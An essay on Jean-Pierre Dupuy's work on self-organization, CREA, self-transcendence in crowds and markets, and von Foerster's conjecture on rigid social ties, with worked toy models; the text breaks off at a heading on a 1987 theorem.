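# Jean-Pierre Dupuy on self-organization, autonomy and technologies that escape their designers

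## CREA, second-order cybernetics and "Ordres et désordres"

Jean-Pierre Dupuy (born 1941) is a French philosopher who trained in mathematics and mining engineering at the École polytechnique in Paris. In *Et l'Ouphipo fut*, Dupuy (2009) credits his break from that school's positivism to Ivan Illich, the critic of industrial society, and René Girard, the literary critic who built a theory of culture on imitation and violence. Much of his work is about how order can form among cells, people or machines without anyone imposing it, and what happens to control when it does.

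Dupuy came to the subject through his criticism of institutions. IEA-USP's *44 livros de JP Dupuy* records that in the 1970s he published on economic choice, the "pharmaceutical invasion" and the "betrayal" of affluence. Lavallée's *Penser l'autonomie, penser la connaissance* (1992) describes this early work as a critique of large "heteronomous" institutions, which destroy people's capacity to run their own lives and produce effects that nobody wanted. In 1976, while Dupuy was staying at CIDOC, Illich's centre in Mexico, Illich put him in touch with Heinz von Foerster, a Viennese-born pioneer of cybernetics. Von Foerster sent him to two biologists, Henri Atlan and Francisco Varela.

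### The two cybernetics

Cybernetics took shape in the United States in the 1940s. Its founders, among them Norbert Wiener, John von Neumann, Claude Shannon, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, wanted a science of the mind that used notions physicists had so far ignored, such as purpose, information and feedback (in which a system's output returns to it as input, as in a thermostat). They debated these ideas with psychologists and anthropologists at the Macy conferences from 1946 to 1953. McCulloch and Pitts had already proposed in 1943 that an idealized neuron, one that fires only when its inputs pass a threshold, carries out an elementary step of logic, which makes a brain built of such neurons a computing machine in principle.

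Dupuy wrote the history of this group in *Aux origines des sciences cognitives* (1994). In an interview, *Je n’ai eu qu’un guide dans ma vie intellectuelle : ne pas m’ennuyer*, Dupuy (2013) calls their project the matrix of today's cognitive science, whose practitioners refused to acknowledge this origin. Havelange (1995), in *Article critique : Jean-Pierre Dupuy, Aux origines des sciences cognitives*, reports that Dupuy reads cybernetics as an attempt to mechanize the human rather than humanize the machine. He also thinks it stopped halfway, because the first cyberneticians had the concept of circular causality but still treated a network as a device with inputs and outputs, built for a task that somebody had set in advance. Their successors were interested in what a network does when left to itself.

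Those successors gathered around von Foerster, who directed the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. Their movement, second-order cybernetics, studied self-organizing systems and counted the observer as part of the system observed. A system self-organizes when its parts interact to form order without a plan or an outside controller. Von Foerster liked the example of the biologist R. Auerbach's experiments. Auerbach completely separated embryonic cells and mixed them up, and the cells regrouped themselves into organs.

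Asking where such a system ends brings in the observer. In *Sur les systèmes auto-organisateurs et leurs environnements*, von Foerster (1960) noted that when no envelope surrounds the system, somebody has to draw the boundary, and a badly chosen region may show no self-organization at all. He knew of no instrument that could determine where the boundary should go.

The idea had a hard time getting accepted even inside cybernetics. W. Ross Ashby, one of the early cyberneticians, set out to prove self-organization logically impossible: it would require a program that programs itself, whereas a program needs a programmer one level up. In Lavallée's account, which draws on the research of Dupuy's colleagues, the way out came from embryology. From 1948 Paul Weiss argued that an embryo is no program. Its surroundings influence its development without controlling it, and the whole and the parts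 determine one another. (Dupuy later listed Ashby among the second cyberneticians, so the border between the two camps was blurrier than a tidy history suggests.)

### Order from noise, closure and autonomy

Von Foerster opened his talk in Chicago in May 1959 by announcing that self-organizing systems do not exist, and he gave his own proof. If a system organized itself, its entropy, a measure of disorder, would fall. The second law of thermodynamics would then require the entropy of its surroundings to rise by at least as much, so the system would disorganize the world around it. If the system were sealed off, its own entropy could only stay level or rise, so it could not become more organized. He kept the term "self-organizing system" only for systems in constant contact with an environment that supplies them with energy and order.

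To say how much order a system has, he borrowed Shannon's measure of redundancy:

R = 1 − H/Hmax

Here H is the system's actual entropy and Hmax is its maximum possible entropy. R is 0 in complete disorder and 1 in complete order. A system can therefore gain order in two ways. Its parts can become more regularly arranged, which lowers H, or the number of possible states can grow, so that Hmax rises proportionally faster than H. Von Foerster imagined a demon inside the system lowering H and another outside it raising Hmax, and showed that each demon's task is easier when the other is also at work.

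Erwin Schrödinger had explained the order in organisms by saying that they feed on order in their environment. Von Foerster added that they also feed on noise. He imagined a great many small, light cubes with a magnetized square glued to every face, shaken in a box full of tiny glass balls that let them slide about. If every face has its north pole outward, the cubes repel one another and nothing much happens. If half of the cubes have one face of the opposite polarity, nearly all of them end up in pairs. If each cube has three north faces meeting at one corner and three south faces meeting at the opposite corner, the cubes form an intricate structure that he thought fit for an exhibition of surrealist sculpture. The shaking supplies energy but no order, and the cubes stick together when a jolt happens to bring opposite poles into contact. The example illustrates the principle of order from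 noise, which holds that random disturbance can raise a system's order or complexity.

He conceded that the example looks nearly trivial once the audience knows about the magnets. The concession matters because a result that nobody planned can still depend heavily on how the parts were designed. Nobody designed the sculpture, and the shaking carried no instructions, but somebody chose the polarity of the faces, and that choice determines whether the box yields scattered cubes, pairs or a sculpture.

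Atlan applied the principle to biology in two books, published in 1972 and 1979, and called it "complexity from noise". He used it to explain how an organism can develop and grow more complex through disturbances that one would expect only to damage it.

Varela instead began by asking what makes a living thing *one* thing. His answer in *Principles of Biological Autonomy* (1979) was organizational closure, a network of processes that produce and sustain one another, so that the system defines its own unity. In a cell, chemical reactions make the membrane, and the membrane keeps the chemicals close enough together for the reactions to continue. The cell still takes in food and expels waste, so closure in this sense does not mean isolation.

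A system with such closure has autonomy, meaning that it follows its own laws. A bacterium qualifies, so the word implies neither consciousness nor free will. It does change how one can deal with the system. In a line that Letourneux (2007) quotes, Varela took conversation as the basic model for our dealings with an autonomous system, and when the results disappoint us we speak of a misunderstanding. (When a thermostat disappoints us, we say that it is broken.)

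Self-organization and autonomy are easy to confuse, but a system can have the first without the second. The cubes in von Foerster's box organize themselves, yet they make no new cubes or magnets, and nothing they do maintains the box.

### From Cerisy to CREA

By the late 1970s in France, workers' self-management (*autogestion*) was a political slogan, and self-regulation and self-reference were fashionable in the sciences. The historian Pierre Rosanvallon called this cluster of "auto-" words the "auto galaxy". Their spread raised the question of where the science stops and the ideology begins when a concept such as self-organization moves from physics to politics. A team of ten researchers, including Dupuy, spent two years on that question.

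They brought the work to a colloquium titled "L'auto-organisation: de la physique au politique", held at Cerisy-la-Salle in Normandy from 10 to 17 June 1981. Paul Dumouchel and Dupuy edited the 556-page proceedings, *L'Auto-organisation* (1983). The meeting had precedents. Triclot (2013), in *Les colloques scientifiques à Cerisy*, counts eight scientific colloquia there between 1970 and 1984 and traces a shift from operational research, the mathematics of management, to the second cybernetics. Esposito and Hörl (2015), in *Reflexivität und System*, connect it with a 1972 colloquium at Royaumont and with a parallel German discussion around the sociologist Niklas Luhmann.

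Dupuy, Dumouchel and the writer Jean-Marie Domenach founded CREA at the École polytechnique in January 1982, with the encouragement of Jean Ullmo, a physicist turned economist who had taught Dupuy there. The initials first stood for a centre of research in "epistemology and autonomy", which became "applied epistemology" in 1987. Atlan set up a sister laboratory that simulated self-organization in networks of formal neurons and supplied CREA with models.

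Mathematical modelling linked the disciplines at CREA, partly for diplomatic reasons. Dupuy recalled that a philosophy centre at an engineering school had to keep something of the mathematical spirit for the school to accept it. Economics and cognitive science both qualified because they offered models, of society and of the mind respectively. He pictured the arrangement as a star, with modelling in the middle and the disciplines on the points. One of the first public seminars put Hobbes, Rousseau, Smith, Tocqueville, Marx, Walras and Keynes "into equations", as Dupuy jokingly puts it, so that the participants could compare them. In his view, French philosophers prefer systems, which are closed and hard to compare, to models, which lend themselves to comparison.

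Havelange objects to this faith in form. She rejects a notion of modelling that ignores what the elements are and how many there are, and she insists that working scientists rely on qualitative intuition as well as mathematics. Her objection is strongest against the step from cells to citizens. If a cell and a parliament share a formal structure, a theorem about that structure holds for both, but finding out whether they share it requires studying cells and parliaments, because no theorem can establish it. CREA's own researchers saw the danger. In a seminar on concepts that migrate between sciences, the philosopher Isabelle Stengers argued that once the controversy over a concept ends, people describe its migration as natural "propagation" if it won acceptance and as "propaganda" if it failed.

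According to Lavallée, from 1984 the centre shifted its focus from the overall results of social processes to the rules and conventions by which people coordinate, because complex social systems are unpredictable. This work led to the "economics of conventions", according to which a market needs a shared cultural frame before anyone can trade. In 1987 about ten new researchers arrived, most of them specialists in epistemology and cognitive science, and the centre took its later name. It closed in December 2011, according to Wikipedia's *Centre de Recherche en Epistémologie Appliquée*.

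### "Ordres et désordres"

In the year CREA opened, Dupuy published *Ordres et désordres: enquête sur un nouveau paradigme* with Seuil. The book is a collection of articles that vary in length, interest and difficulty, as Andrée Fortin complained in Nuit blanche's *Commentaires* (1983), although its subtitle, "an inquiry into a new paradigm", suggests a systematic treatise. The publisher's description lists the thinkers Dupuy tries to connect: Atlan, Varela, von Foerster, Girard, Illich, the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis and the sociologist Edgar Morin.

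Fortin reads all the essays in "Ordres et désordres" as addressing one question, how to escape totalitarianism and build an autonomous, decentralized society. She says Dupuy could just as well have called the book "an inquiry into autonomy, from the living subject to the social subject". The fourth chapter, "Vers une science de l'autonomie" (first published as an article in 1980), states the problem most clearly. People who want a society of free and equal individuals, without sacred foundations, still need laws and institutions with some minimum of stability. But everyone can now see that these laws could have been otherwise. Dupuy asks whether people can give meaning to something they know to be at least partly arbitrary.

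Dupuy proposes to free the concept of autonomy from the ideology around it and make it rigorous, with the help of Atlan and Varela. He also notes that the two biologists set out to study the logic of living things and found that they could not separate it from the logic of *knowing* living things, which brings back the observer of second-order cybernetics. In the introduction, he ties this to his earlier quarrel with heteronomous institutions. He therefore started with a political problem and then looked to biology for concepts that would fit it, which gives some reason to check the fit carefully.

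Fortin was won over, with reservations. She admired how Dupuy brought Girard's theory of the scapegoat into the same logic as the rest, which she had not expected to succeed. She also noted that he avoids revelling in complexity, a fault he finds in Morin, but warned that the book raises more questions than it answers.

### A productive failure

Thirty years later, Dupuy called both cybernetics and CREA "productive failures". He means that their leaders lost the mastery they were aiming for, but that this loss left room for encounters nobody had planned. He borrows Atlan's phrase "organizing chance" to describe this, applying the theory of order from noise to the people who had promoted it. At CREA he tried and failed to get the psychologists of reasoning to work with the economists of rationality, which he calls a waste ("Quel gâchis!"). But he also thanks God that he never managed to impose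 more coherence, because great things came out of the disorder.

Dupuy is blunter about the general paradigm, which he says did not really take hold ("Bref, cela ne prit pas vraiment"). The first cyberneticians had treated psychology, biology and sociology as territories to conquer, and had tried to be interdisciplinary by themselves. He says the Cerisy group repeated the mistake with a very abstract theory built around order from noise. Economists could reply, with good reason, that their theory of the market already described a spontaneous, self-regulating order.

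Dupuy may be conceding too much here. In *La science économique et l'auto-organisation*, the economist Jacques Lesourne gives a less flattering reason for his colleagues' indifference, namely that mathematical economics rests on equilibrium and they resist any innovation that does not start inside it. The standard theory of market equilibrium, which goes back to Léon Walras, relied on an imaginary auctioneer who calls out prices until supply matches demand. An order that needs an auctioneer is hardly self-organized in von Foerster's sense. Dupuy himself remarks that newer market theories have dropped this "cumbersome" figure, which suggests that the economists of 1981 still had something to learn from Cerisy.

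Dupuy adds that the ideas are flourishing, but in separate fields. He names the physics of disordered systems, the new market theories, geography, and theoretical biology, where researchers have tired of the metaphor of a genetic "program". Esposito and Hörl describe a similar separation between countries, with few German scholars now reading Atlan or Dupuy and few French scholars reading Luhmann. Havelange had already wondered, about Dupuy's history of cybernetics, why this should disappoint him if scientists arrive at autonomy and complexity anyway, without cybernetics or even against it. Dupuy thinks it matters because the fields do not talk to one another. He wonders whether they would have talked more if nobody had tried to unite them under one grand theory, and doubts it.

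## Self-transcendence: how a group produces what seems to stand above it

The general theory that the Cerisy group built around order from noise never took hold, but Dupuy kept one part of it and used it for more than thirty years. This is self-transcendence, the process by which a group produces something that then appears to stand outside and above it. (He also says self-externalization or self-exteriorization, and means the same thing.)

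People act on one another, and out of their actions comes a common point of reference, such as a price or a leader. They take it for a fact of the outside world and adjust their behaviour to it, and their adjustments keep it in place. Dupuy calls such a reference point an endogenous fixed point. It is endogenous because it comes from inside the group, and "fixed point" is the mathematical term for a value that a function leaves unchanged:

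f(x*) = x*

Every trader in a market treats the current price as given. For most starting prices, their combined buying and selling produces a different price, so the price moves. When it produces the same price they started with, nothing that happens in the market gives them any reason to doubt that the price existed independently of their trading.

### An urn that makes its own bias

Pólya's urn, a standard model in probability theory, shows how a process can produce a value that looks as if it had been there all along. The urn starts with one black ball and one white ball. Somebody draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The first draw is black with probability 1/2. If it is black, the urn holds two black balls and one white, so the next draw is black with probability 2/3. After a second black, the probability rises to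 3/4. The probability of three blacks in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, twice that of three heads in a row from a fair coin.

Early draws change the share of black balls far more than late ones. The first draw moves it from 1/2 to either 2/3 or 1/3. Once the urn holds 100 balls, 70 of them black, the next draw can move the share only to 70.3% or 69.3%. So the share settles, and from then on the urn behaves much as if some law had set the share at about 70%. But a second urn with the same start may settle at 12%, and before the first draw every final share between 0 and 100% is equally likely.

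The urn behaves as if a law had fixed its proportion in advance. Suppose somebody secretly picks a number p between 0 and 1, with no value favoured, and then keeps tossing a coin that lands heads with probability p. Every sequence of heads and tails has exactly the same probability as the matching sequence of black and white balls. (Two blacks followed by a white, for instance, have probability 1/12 either way.) Someone who sees only the draws from one urn therefore cannot tell whether they produced the proportion or revealed one that was already set.

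*History Matters*, a paper on simulating Pólya's urn with a spreadsheet, connects the urn with path dependence, where historical accident decides the final equilibrium. Its examples include the QWERTY keyboard and the victory of the petrol engine over steam. The urn leaves out one step of self-transcendence, in which the members of a group form an opinion about what they have collectively produced. Suppose that a town has two cafés with one regular customer each, and that every newcomer copies a customer picked at random. This is Pólya's urn with people in place of balls, and a newcomer who finds 70% of the town in one café will probably conclude that it has better coffee.

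### The leader and the panic

In his book on group psychology, Freud took the army and the church as his model crowds. The members' love for a leader holds such a crowd together by limiting each member's love of self. But the leader seems to have kept all the self-love that everyone else gave up, which leaves the puzzle of how the least social person in the group ends up at its centre.

Dupuy (2017), in *Social Self–Organization and Self–Deconstruction*, answers that Freud reverses cause and effect. In Dupuy's account, leaders desire themselves because everyone around them shows them to be desirable. He calls this self-love "pseudo-narcissism" because it depends on how others see them. The crowd treats the leader as an outside point of reference, though its own attention put the leader in that position.

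Dupuy goes further than he needs to when he denies that leaders owe their position to any personal quality. If Pólya's urn starts with two black balls and one white, black ends up in the majority with probability 3/4. A small head start improves the odds considerably without deciding the outcome, and charisma might work the same way.

Freud's second puzzle is about panic. When the leader vanishes, the ties between the members break and each of them thinks only of escape, so by Freud's account the crowd has fallen apart. Yet a stampede looks like the clearest example of a crowd. Dupuy resolves the puzzle by arguing that the collective movement has replaced the leader as the crowd's fixed point. The movement consists only of people running, but each of them experiences it as an outside force.

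Dupuy finds the same double picture in Émile Durkheim, the founder of French sociology. Durkheim explained in two ways why society seems to stand above its members. One was that institutions and language form us before we can form them, and the other was that the individual dissolves into the crowd in moments of "effervescence", such as a carnival. Order produces the effect in the first explanation and disorder in the second, which is less odd if a single mechanism produces it in both.

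The stampede is probably the better of the two examples, because it plainly consists of nothing but its members' behaviour. It also has no one in charge who could agree to change course, as a general might if officers asked.

### Prices and slumps

Dupuy titled a 1983 article "De l'économie considérée comme théorie de la foule" (roughly, "economics considered as a theory of the crowd"). Thirty years later he explained the connection between economics and crowds to a conference of economists in Hong Kong. *Crisis and the Sacred* (Dupuy, 2013) treats prices as the simplest case of self-transcendence, because traders experience prices as hard facts even though their own combined choices set them.

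He credits John Maynard Keynes with seeing that quantities can work in the same way. If all firms expect to sell everything they can make, they hire everyone, and the wages they pay buy the whole output. If they all expect to sell only 70% of that, they lay people off, and the remaining wages buy only 70%, as the firms predicted. Both states are fixed points. A single firm cannot escape the second by hiring more people, because its new workers will spend most of their wages elsewhere. The result is absurd, because firms are short of customers while unemployed people who would gladly buy their goods have no wages to spend.

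Dupuy thinks that a market always organizes itself, even in a panic, by producing "forces" that dominate the people whose actions make them up. A market can therefore organize itself and still do great harm. He thinks critics of capitalism lost sight of this after the crash of 2008. They complain that the market fails to regulate itself, whereas an earlier generation, influenced by Marx, complained that it does regulate itself and so escapes human control.

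He adds that the authorities made the panic worse in 2008 and 2009 by injecting huge sums to reassure the markets, because investors concluded that only panic could explain such measures. He cites no market data for this, and it is hard to know how much worse things would have been without the money. His general point, that an announcement must account for the reaction to it, does not depend on this episode. *Living with uncertainty* (Dupuy and Grinbaum, 2005) builds its model of projected time on this idea, with the forecast as the fixed point.

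Friedrich Hayek, the Austrian economist and social philosopher, also saw that people submit to forces of their own making, but he welcomed it. Dupuy compares him with Rousseau, whom Hayek counted among his opponents. Both thought that people lose their freedom when they depend on another person's arbitrary will, and both sought the remedy in an impersonal rule that stands above everyone, Rousseau in the law of the state and Hayek in the market. Hayek also expected the market to bring social peace, because people who lose their jobs would know that nobody intended it, and so would not feel humiliated or have anyone to envy or resent.

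Hayek gave a similar account of moral rules. In Petitot's reconstruction (*Complex Methodological Individualism*, 2016), groups with useful rules do better than other groups, but no individual can work out why the rules are useful. People therefore obey them as duties that seem to have nothing to do with consequences, even though the rules were selected for their consequences over the group's history.

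Hayek was confident that these blind forces push in the right direction. The idea of a fixed point doesn't support that confidence, and the Keynesian slump is a counterexample. Hayek needed his theory of cultural evolution to justify it, and that theory is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### Violence that contains itself

One tradition, from Marx onwards, holds that the economy is violent. An older one, which the historian Albert Hirschman traced back to Montesquieu and the Scottish Enlightenment, held that the pursuit of gain would tame the violent passions. While rereading Adam Smith, Dupuy found a way to accept both. In Smith, he says, the economy *contains* violence in both senses of the verb: it has violence within it and holds violence in check.

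Dupuy argues that Adam Smith's individuals want wealth because it brings them the admiration of others, and that this admiration is mixed with envy. This differs from the common reading, in which selfish individuals produce general prosperity without meaning to. For Dupuy, the pursuit of gain still contains the destructive passions, but it also keeps them from tearing society apart.

Dupuy came across Girard's work at about the same time and recognized the structure, which he describes as a huge intellectual shock. In Girard's theory, people imitate one another's desires, become rivals for the same things and slide into general violence, until they all turn on a single victim. The killing restores peace, and the group comes to regard the source of that peace as sacred. From then on, rituals and prohibitions limit violence by using small, regulated doses of it. Carnival and similar rites require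 people to do what the rules forbid for the rest of the year. Girard uses the Gospel phrase "Satan expels Satan" to describe this whole process.

Le Cardinal (2009), in *A la recherche de modeles formels de la genese*, explains that Girard attracted Dupuy because he describes, with very few assumptions, how a society comes into being, whereas a structural theory describes one that already exists. Imitation is enough both to divide people, by making them rivals, and to unite them, by drawing them all to the same victim.

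Dupuy kept the structure of Girard's theory but changed its conclusion. Girard believed that Christianity had exposed the victim's innocence and so broken the mechanism, leaving humanity to choose between unlimited violence and a conversion to love. Dupuy wondered why, in that case, modern societies had not already destroyed themselves. He and Paul Dumouchel answered in *L'Enfer des choses* (1979) that the economy serves the same function as the sacred by other means.

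This view resembles Bernard Mandeville's "private vices, public benefits", in which a good order makes use of bad motives and good remains superior to bad. But Dupuy holds that the violence that restrains is the same as the violence it restrains, and that people who draw a clean line between them, such as between the "real" economy and speculation, are looking for a scapegoat.

In the Hong Kong paper, Dupuy says that a market produces its own outside force even in a panic. A few pages later he says that the economy is losing its capacity for self-transcendence, and that this is the deeper meaning of the crisis. He does not resolve the tension between these claims. Both can be true only if "self-transcendence" has two meanings: producing a force that dominates the group's members, which a panicking market does, and producing a rule that limits them, which it fails to do.

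### Varela and the tangled hierarchy

Dupuy developed much of this in conversation with Varela over more than 25 years. They organized a conference at Stanford called "Understanding Origins", which compared the stories that different sciences tell about beginnings, from the origin of the universe to the origin of money. It took place from 13 to 16 September 1987, according to *Understanding origins* (Varela and Dupuy, 1992), the volume that came out of the meeting. Dupuy later dated it to September 1986, but the volume is more reliable because it was written much closer to the event and gives the exact days. The invitation came from a Stanford programme that Girard directed. Followers of Jacques Derrida, who regarded the search for origins as meaningless, declined to attend.

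The introduction the two men wrote together deals with them anyway. Its central idea is a pattern that Douglas Hofstadter had named the tangled hierarchy, in which each of two levels is in some respect above the other. A crowd and its leader are an example, since the leader commands the crowd but gets that position from it.

Louis Dumont, an anthropologist who studied India, found the pattern in the relation between priest and king. The Brahmin stands above the king because the sacred ranks above everything else. In worldly matters the king stands above the Brahmin, but worldly matters rank lower, so the reversal confirms the hierarchy. Dumont considered such a reversal characteristic of a social whole that exists before its parts.

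Derrida found it in philosophy. Plato ranks direct knowledge of the truth above writing, which he treats as a poor substitute, yet he describes that knowledge as *written* in the soul. The superior term depends on the inferior one, and for Derrida this shows that no whole is ever complete in itself.

Dumont and Derrida have little in common, yet they describe the same pattern. Dumont takes it as proof that wholes exist, Derrida as proof that they cannot. Varela's biological theory of autonomous systems offered a third reading, in which the tangle is the form of the process by which a whole makes itself. As with a cell and its membrane, it makes no sense to ask which of the two levels comes first. On this view, Dupuy can say that Dumont looks only at the finished order, that Derrida looks only at the crisis beneath it, and that both miss how the order contains the crisis, both including it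 and keeping it in check.

The solution is elegant, but Dupuy writes that it would require showing that the same mechanisms build and dissolve a conventional order. He argues for this through his reading of Freud on crowds and panic. The priest and the king share a logical form with the crowd, but that alone does not show that the same process produced all three.

### Does the pattern explain anything?

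Varela was reluctant to extend his ideas about living things to society. Others were bolder, including Niklas Luhmann and Varela's former collaborator Humberto Maturana. Dupuy says that Varela was more indulgent towards Dupuy's own work because it looks for ideas of the same form in older social philosophy, rather than applying biology to society. Dupuy uses the theory of autonomous systems to find those ideas and make them more coherent.

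This answers the charge of smuggling, at least in part. Hayek is weak support because, as Dupuy points out, he knew cybernetics from early on, so cybernetic ideas in his work are no surprise. Smith and Durkheim are stronger support. But a reader who looks for one pattern in a large library will probably find it, and finding it shows only that great social theorists thought this way, not that crowds and markets behave as those theorists believed.

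Michelsen (2007), in *Autotranscendence and Creative Organization*, draws a different criticism from Castoriadis. He objects that Dupuy's model leaves no place for deliberation, because the collective result comes from people's actions without anyone designing it, and that the model does not explain what the result means to those who have to live with it. Castoriadis held that societies create themselves by producing new institutions and meanings that cannot be reduced to their elements. This creation has to work with nature and the past, but neither determines it. Michelsen wonders whether Dupuy remains "too cybernetic (or too liberal)" to see this.

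Pólya's urn illustrates the complaint. It can settle at any mixture of black and white, but no sequence of draws will produce a red ball. One could add a special ball that brings in a new colour whenever somebody draws it, but the novelty would appear only because the person who wrote the rules had provided for it. A model of this kind can explain why a town favours one café, but not how anybody came up with the idea of a café.

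Dupuy replies that Castoriadis falls into holism without noticing. If society as such does the creating, it becomes a being above its members, which is the illusion that self-transcendence is supposed to explain. This criticism seems right as far as it goes. Castoriadis often wrote that a new form simply "happens to be" when he should have explained how it arises, but Dupuy's theory doesn't explain this either.

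The most damaging objection to Dupuy's scheme follows from Le Cardinal's remark that the idea of emergence lets us describe new collective properties once they have appeared, but doesn't tell us why they appear. If a crowd obeys its leader, Dupuy's scheme treats the leader as the fixed point, and if the crowd stampedes, it treats the stampede as the fixed point. Calm and panicking markets both count as self-organized. It is hard to think of anything a crowd could do that would count against the scheme, and a scheme that fits every outcome cannot predict which one will occur.

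Dupuy calls his general position complex methodological individualism. Ordinary methodological individualism explains social facts by the actions of individuals. In the complex version, individuals are still the only causes, but their interactions can produce collective patterns with laws of their own. Petitot, who shares this position, shows what a working model of it can do.

He starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, although both would gain by cooperating. In a version by Martin Nowak and Robert May, the players sit on a grid and each plays with eight neighbours. Two cooperators earn 1 each. A defector who meets a cooperator earns b, and every other payoff is 0. After each round, every player copies whoever scored best in the neighbourhood. At the start, a randomly chosen half of the players cooperate.

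The outcome depends on b. Cooperation comes to dominate when b is below 1.8, and defection does when b is above 2. In Petitot's run with b = 1.5, defectors nearly wipe out the cooperators within two steps, but a few clusters of cooperators survive and spread until they hold most of the grid. With b = 2.1, defection takes over immediately and permanently. At 1.85 neither strategy takes over, and clusters of cooperators grow among the defectors, with pockets of defectors inside them and smaller clusters of cooperators inside those pockets.

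The model answers le Cardinal by giving a numerical condition for when a collective pattern forms and which one it will be. It relies on imitation, as Girard's theory does. It also fits Dupuy's view better than Hayek's, which Petitot wants to support, because the same unplanned process leads to general cooperation or general ruin depending on one payoff.

But the players on the grid have information only about their neighbours. They share no common reference point, and none of them mistakes the pattern for something external. The simulation therefore covers how a pattern arises and sustains itself, but not how it comes to seem external to the group that produces it, which is what gives self-transcendence its name. Explaining that would require a condition under which the members of a group stop recognizing their own work. Von Foerster's conjecture is an attempt to state such a condition in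 terms of how rigid the ties between members are.

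## Von Foerster's conjecture: when the whole escapes its members

Von Foerster conjectured that a group seems to its members to move by itself when the ties between them are rigid. If each person's behaviour follows closely from everyone else's, no one can do much to change what the group does. Von Foerster's technical term for "rigid" was "trivial", a word he also applied to machines.

### Trivial and non-trivial machines

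Von Foerster's *Understanding Understanding* (2003), a collection of his essays, has diagrams of both kinds of machine. A trivial machine always gives the same output for the same input. A very small one might work like this:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| A | 1 |
| B | 2 |

Anyone who tries each input once knows all there is to know about it. A non-trivial machine's output also depends on its internal state, which the inputs can change:

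| State | Input | Output | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | A | 1 | II |
| I | B | 2 | I |
| II | A | 2 | I |
| II | B | 1 | II |

If this machine starts in state I, the inputs A, B, A, B produce 1, 1, 2, 2. Each input has given both outputs, so someone who can't see the state might think the machine was behaving randomly, although it follows its table exactly. There are only 4 ways to fill in the trivial machine's outputs with 1s and 2s, but 256 ways to fill in this machine's outputs and next states, so working out its table by experiment is much harder.

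Von Foerster used the term "trivialization" for making a system predictable by tying each input to a single output. Chavalarias (2015), in *Rencontre improbable entre von Foerster et Snowden*, quotes a 1972 text in which von Foerster accepts that trivializing the environment can be useful but warns that "trivialization is a dangerous panacea when man applies it to himself". Von Foerster thought that people in a healthy society see one another as non-trivial.

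### A seminar in Cuernavaca

The conjecture began as a comment on Illich's idea of counterproductivity. Illich argued that once an activity that relies on tools grows past a certain scale, it defeats its own purpose and eventually threatens the whole society. For example, people buy cars to save time, but together they fill the roads until everyone is slow. Dupuy later put the idea more sharply, saying that medicine ruins health, school makes people stupid and transport immobilizes them.

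In 1976 von Foerster spoke at a seminar Illich was giving in Cuernavaca, Mexico, where CIDOC was based. Chavalarias (2016), in *The unlikely encounter between von Foerster and Snowden*, gives an English version of his comment as Dupuy reported it. Von Foerster said that Illich was describing a circular relation between a whole and its parts, in which individuals are tied to one another and to the whole. He then defined how trivial the ties between individuals are. If an observer already knows how everyone else behaves, the ties are more trivial the less the observer learns from the behaviour of the one remaining person.

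In Shannon's notation, one can write this as

H(Xᵢ | X₋ᵢ)

which is the uncertainty that remains about person i's behaviour once the behaviour of all the others is known. With perfectly rigid ties it is zero.

Von Foerster conjectured that the more trivial the ties between individuals are, the more the behaviour of the whole will appear to them as "having its own dynamics which escape their control".

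It is uncertain how much of this von Foerster said. Muniesa (2025), in *Estrangement of Meaning in a Wealth of Information*, finds no direct statement of the conjecture in von Foerster's published work. The book to which Dupuy refers his readers discusses what an experimenter can learn by turning a non-trivial machine into a trivial one, but not alienation, and Muniesa concludes that the idea is entirely Dupuy's. That is probably too strong. According to Vivien and Dicks (2019), in *De la légende dorée aux querelles d’héritage*, Dupuy gave a talk on "von Foerster's conjecture" as early as May 1976, so he didn't attach the name decades later. Von Foerster also had plenty of time to disown the idea, since he lived until 2002 and Dupuy, in Metanexus' *Cybernetics Is An Antihumanism*, remembers him as a great friend. The exact wording may still owe a good deal to Dupuy, who is the only source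 for it. He described the conversation in the introduction to "Ordres et désordres" six years after that talk, and the version that Chavalarias quotes comes from a 2006 text.

Dupuy gave the talk in May 1976 to the Groupe des Dix, a circle of scientists, politicians and other intellectuals who had met in Paris about once a month since 1968. He hoped to meet Atlan, who was a member. He later recalled that he presented his "obsession" at the time clumsily to a sceptical audience, and that only Atlan saw the point. Atlan helped to prove the conjecture eleven years later.

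### Inside and outside

Von Foerster admitted that the conjecture sounds paradoxical, because rigid ties ought to make a system easier to master. He said they do for an outside observer, who can model the system and predict where it is heading. But the members feel unable to change its course, which increasingly seems fated to them, even though it consists only of their own reactions to what they expect it to be.

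"Escape" here means that rigidity makes the members lose influence over the whole. An outside observer finds a rigid system less surprising than a loose one, so the conjecture differs from Dupuy's later claim about technologies that surprise their own designers.

Muniesa compares a craft workshop with an assembly line, and a bazaar with an electronic auction in which an algorithm sorts anonymous bids. Economists find the bazaar very hard to model and the auction very easy. But people in the bazaar can recognize, from the inside, that they are making something together, which is much harder for someone who only submits bids on a screen.

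A vote among three people illustrates both sides of the paradox, though this toy example is much simpler than the 1987 theorem. The three vote yes or no repeatedly. In each round, each person independently votes with the previous majority with probability q and against it with probability 1 − q.

One person's vote decides the outcome only when the other two differ. Either of those two may be the one who repeats the last majority, so the probability of this is

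2q(1 − q)

An outsider who bets on the last majority wins if all three voters repeat it, or if exactly two of them do. The probability of winning is therefore

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

| q | One person's vote decides | The outsider's bet wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.972 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |

When q is 0.5, the voters are in effect tossing coins. Each has a good chance of deciding the outcome, and the outsider can only guess it. When q is 0.9, a given voter decides fewer than one vote in five, and a majority lasts for about 36 votes on average, compared with two when q is 0.5. When q is 1, the majority never changes, and a single voter who dissented would lose two to one.

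Voters can also be rigid without conforming. If all three always vote *against* the last majority, so that q is 0, the outcome flips every time. The outsider can again predict it perfectly, and again no single vote ever decides the outcome.

The example also suggests that influence can move elsewhere when the members lose it. When q is 1, the first majority lasts forever, so anyone who decided the first vote has also decided all the later ones. If the voters learn the last result from an announcement, an outsider can also gain influence by falsifying it. When q is 0.9, a false report of a "yes" produces a real "yes" 97.2% of the time.

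Chavalarias applies the conjecture to online platforms with this danger in mind. Companies sell fake followers by the thousand, and in 2011 the *Guardian* reported that the US military was looking for software to run crowds of invented users. He argues that such tricks work better as the ties between real users become more rigid.

### The theorem of 1987

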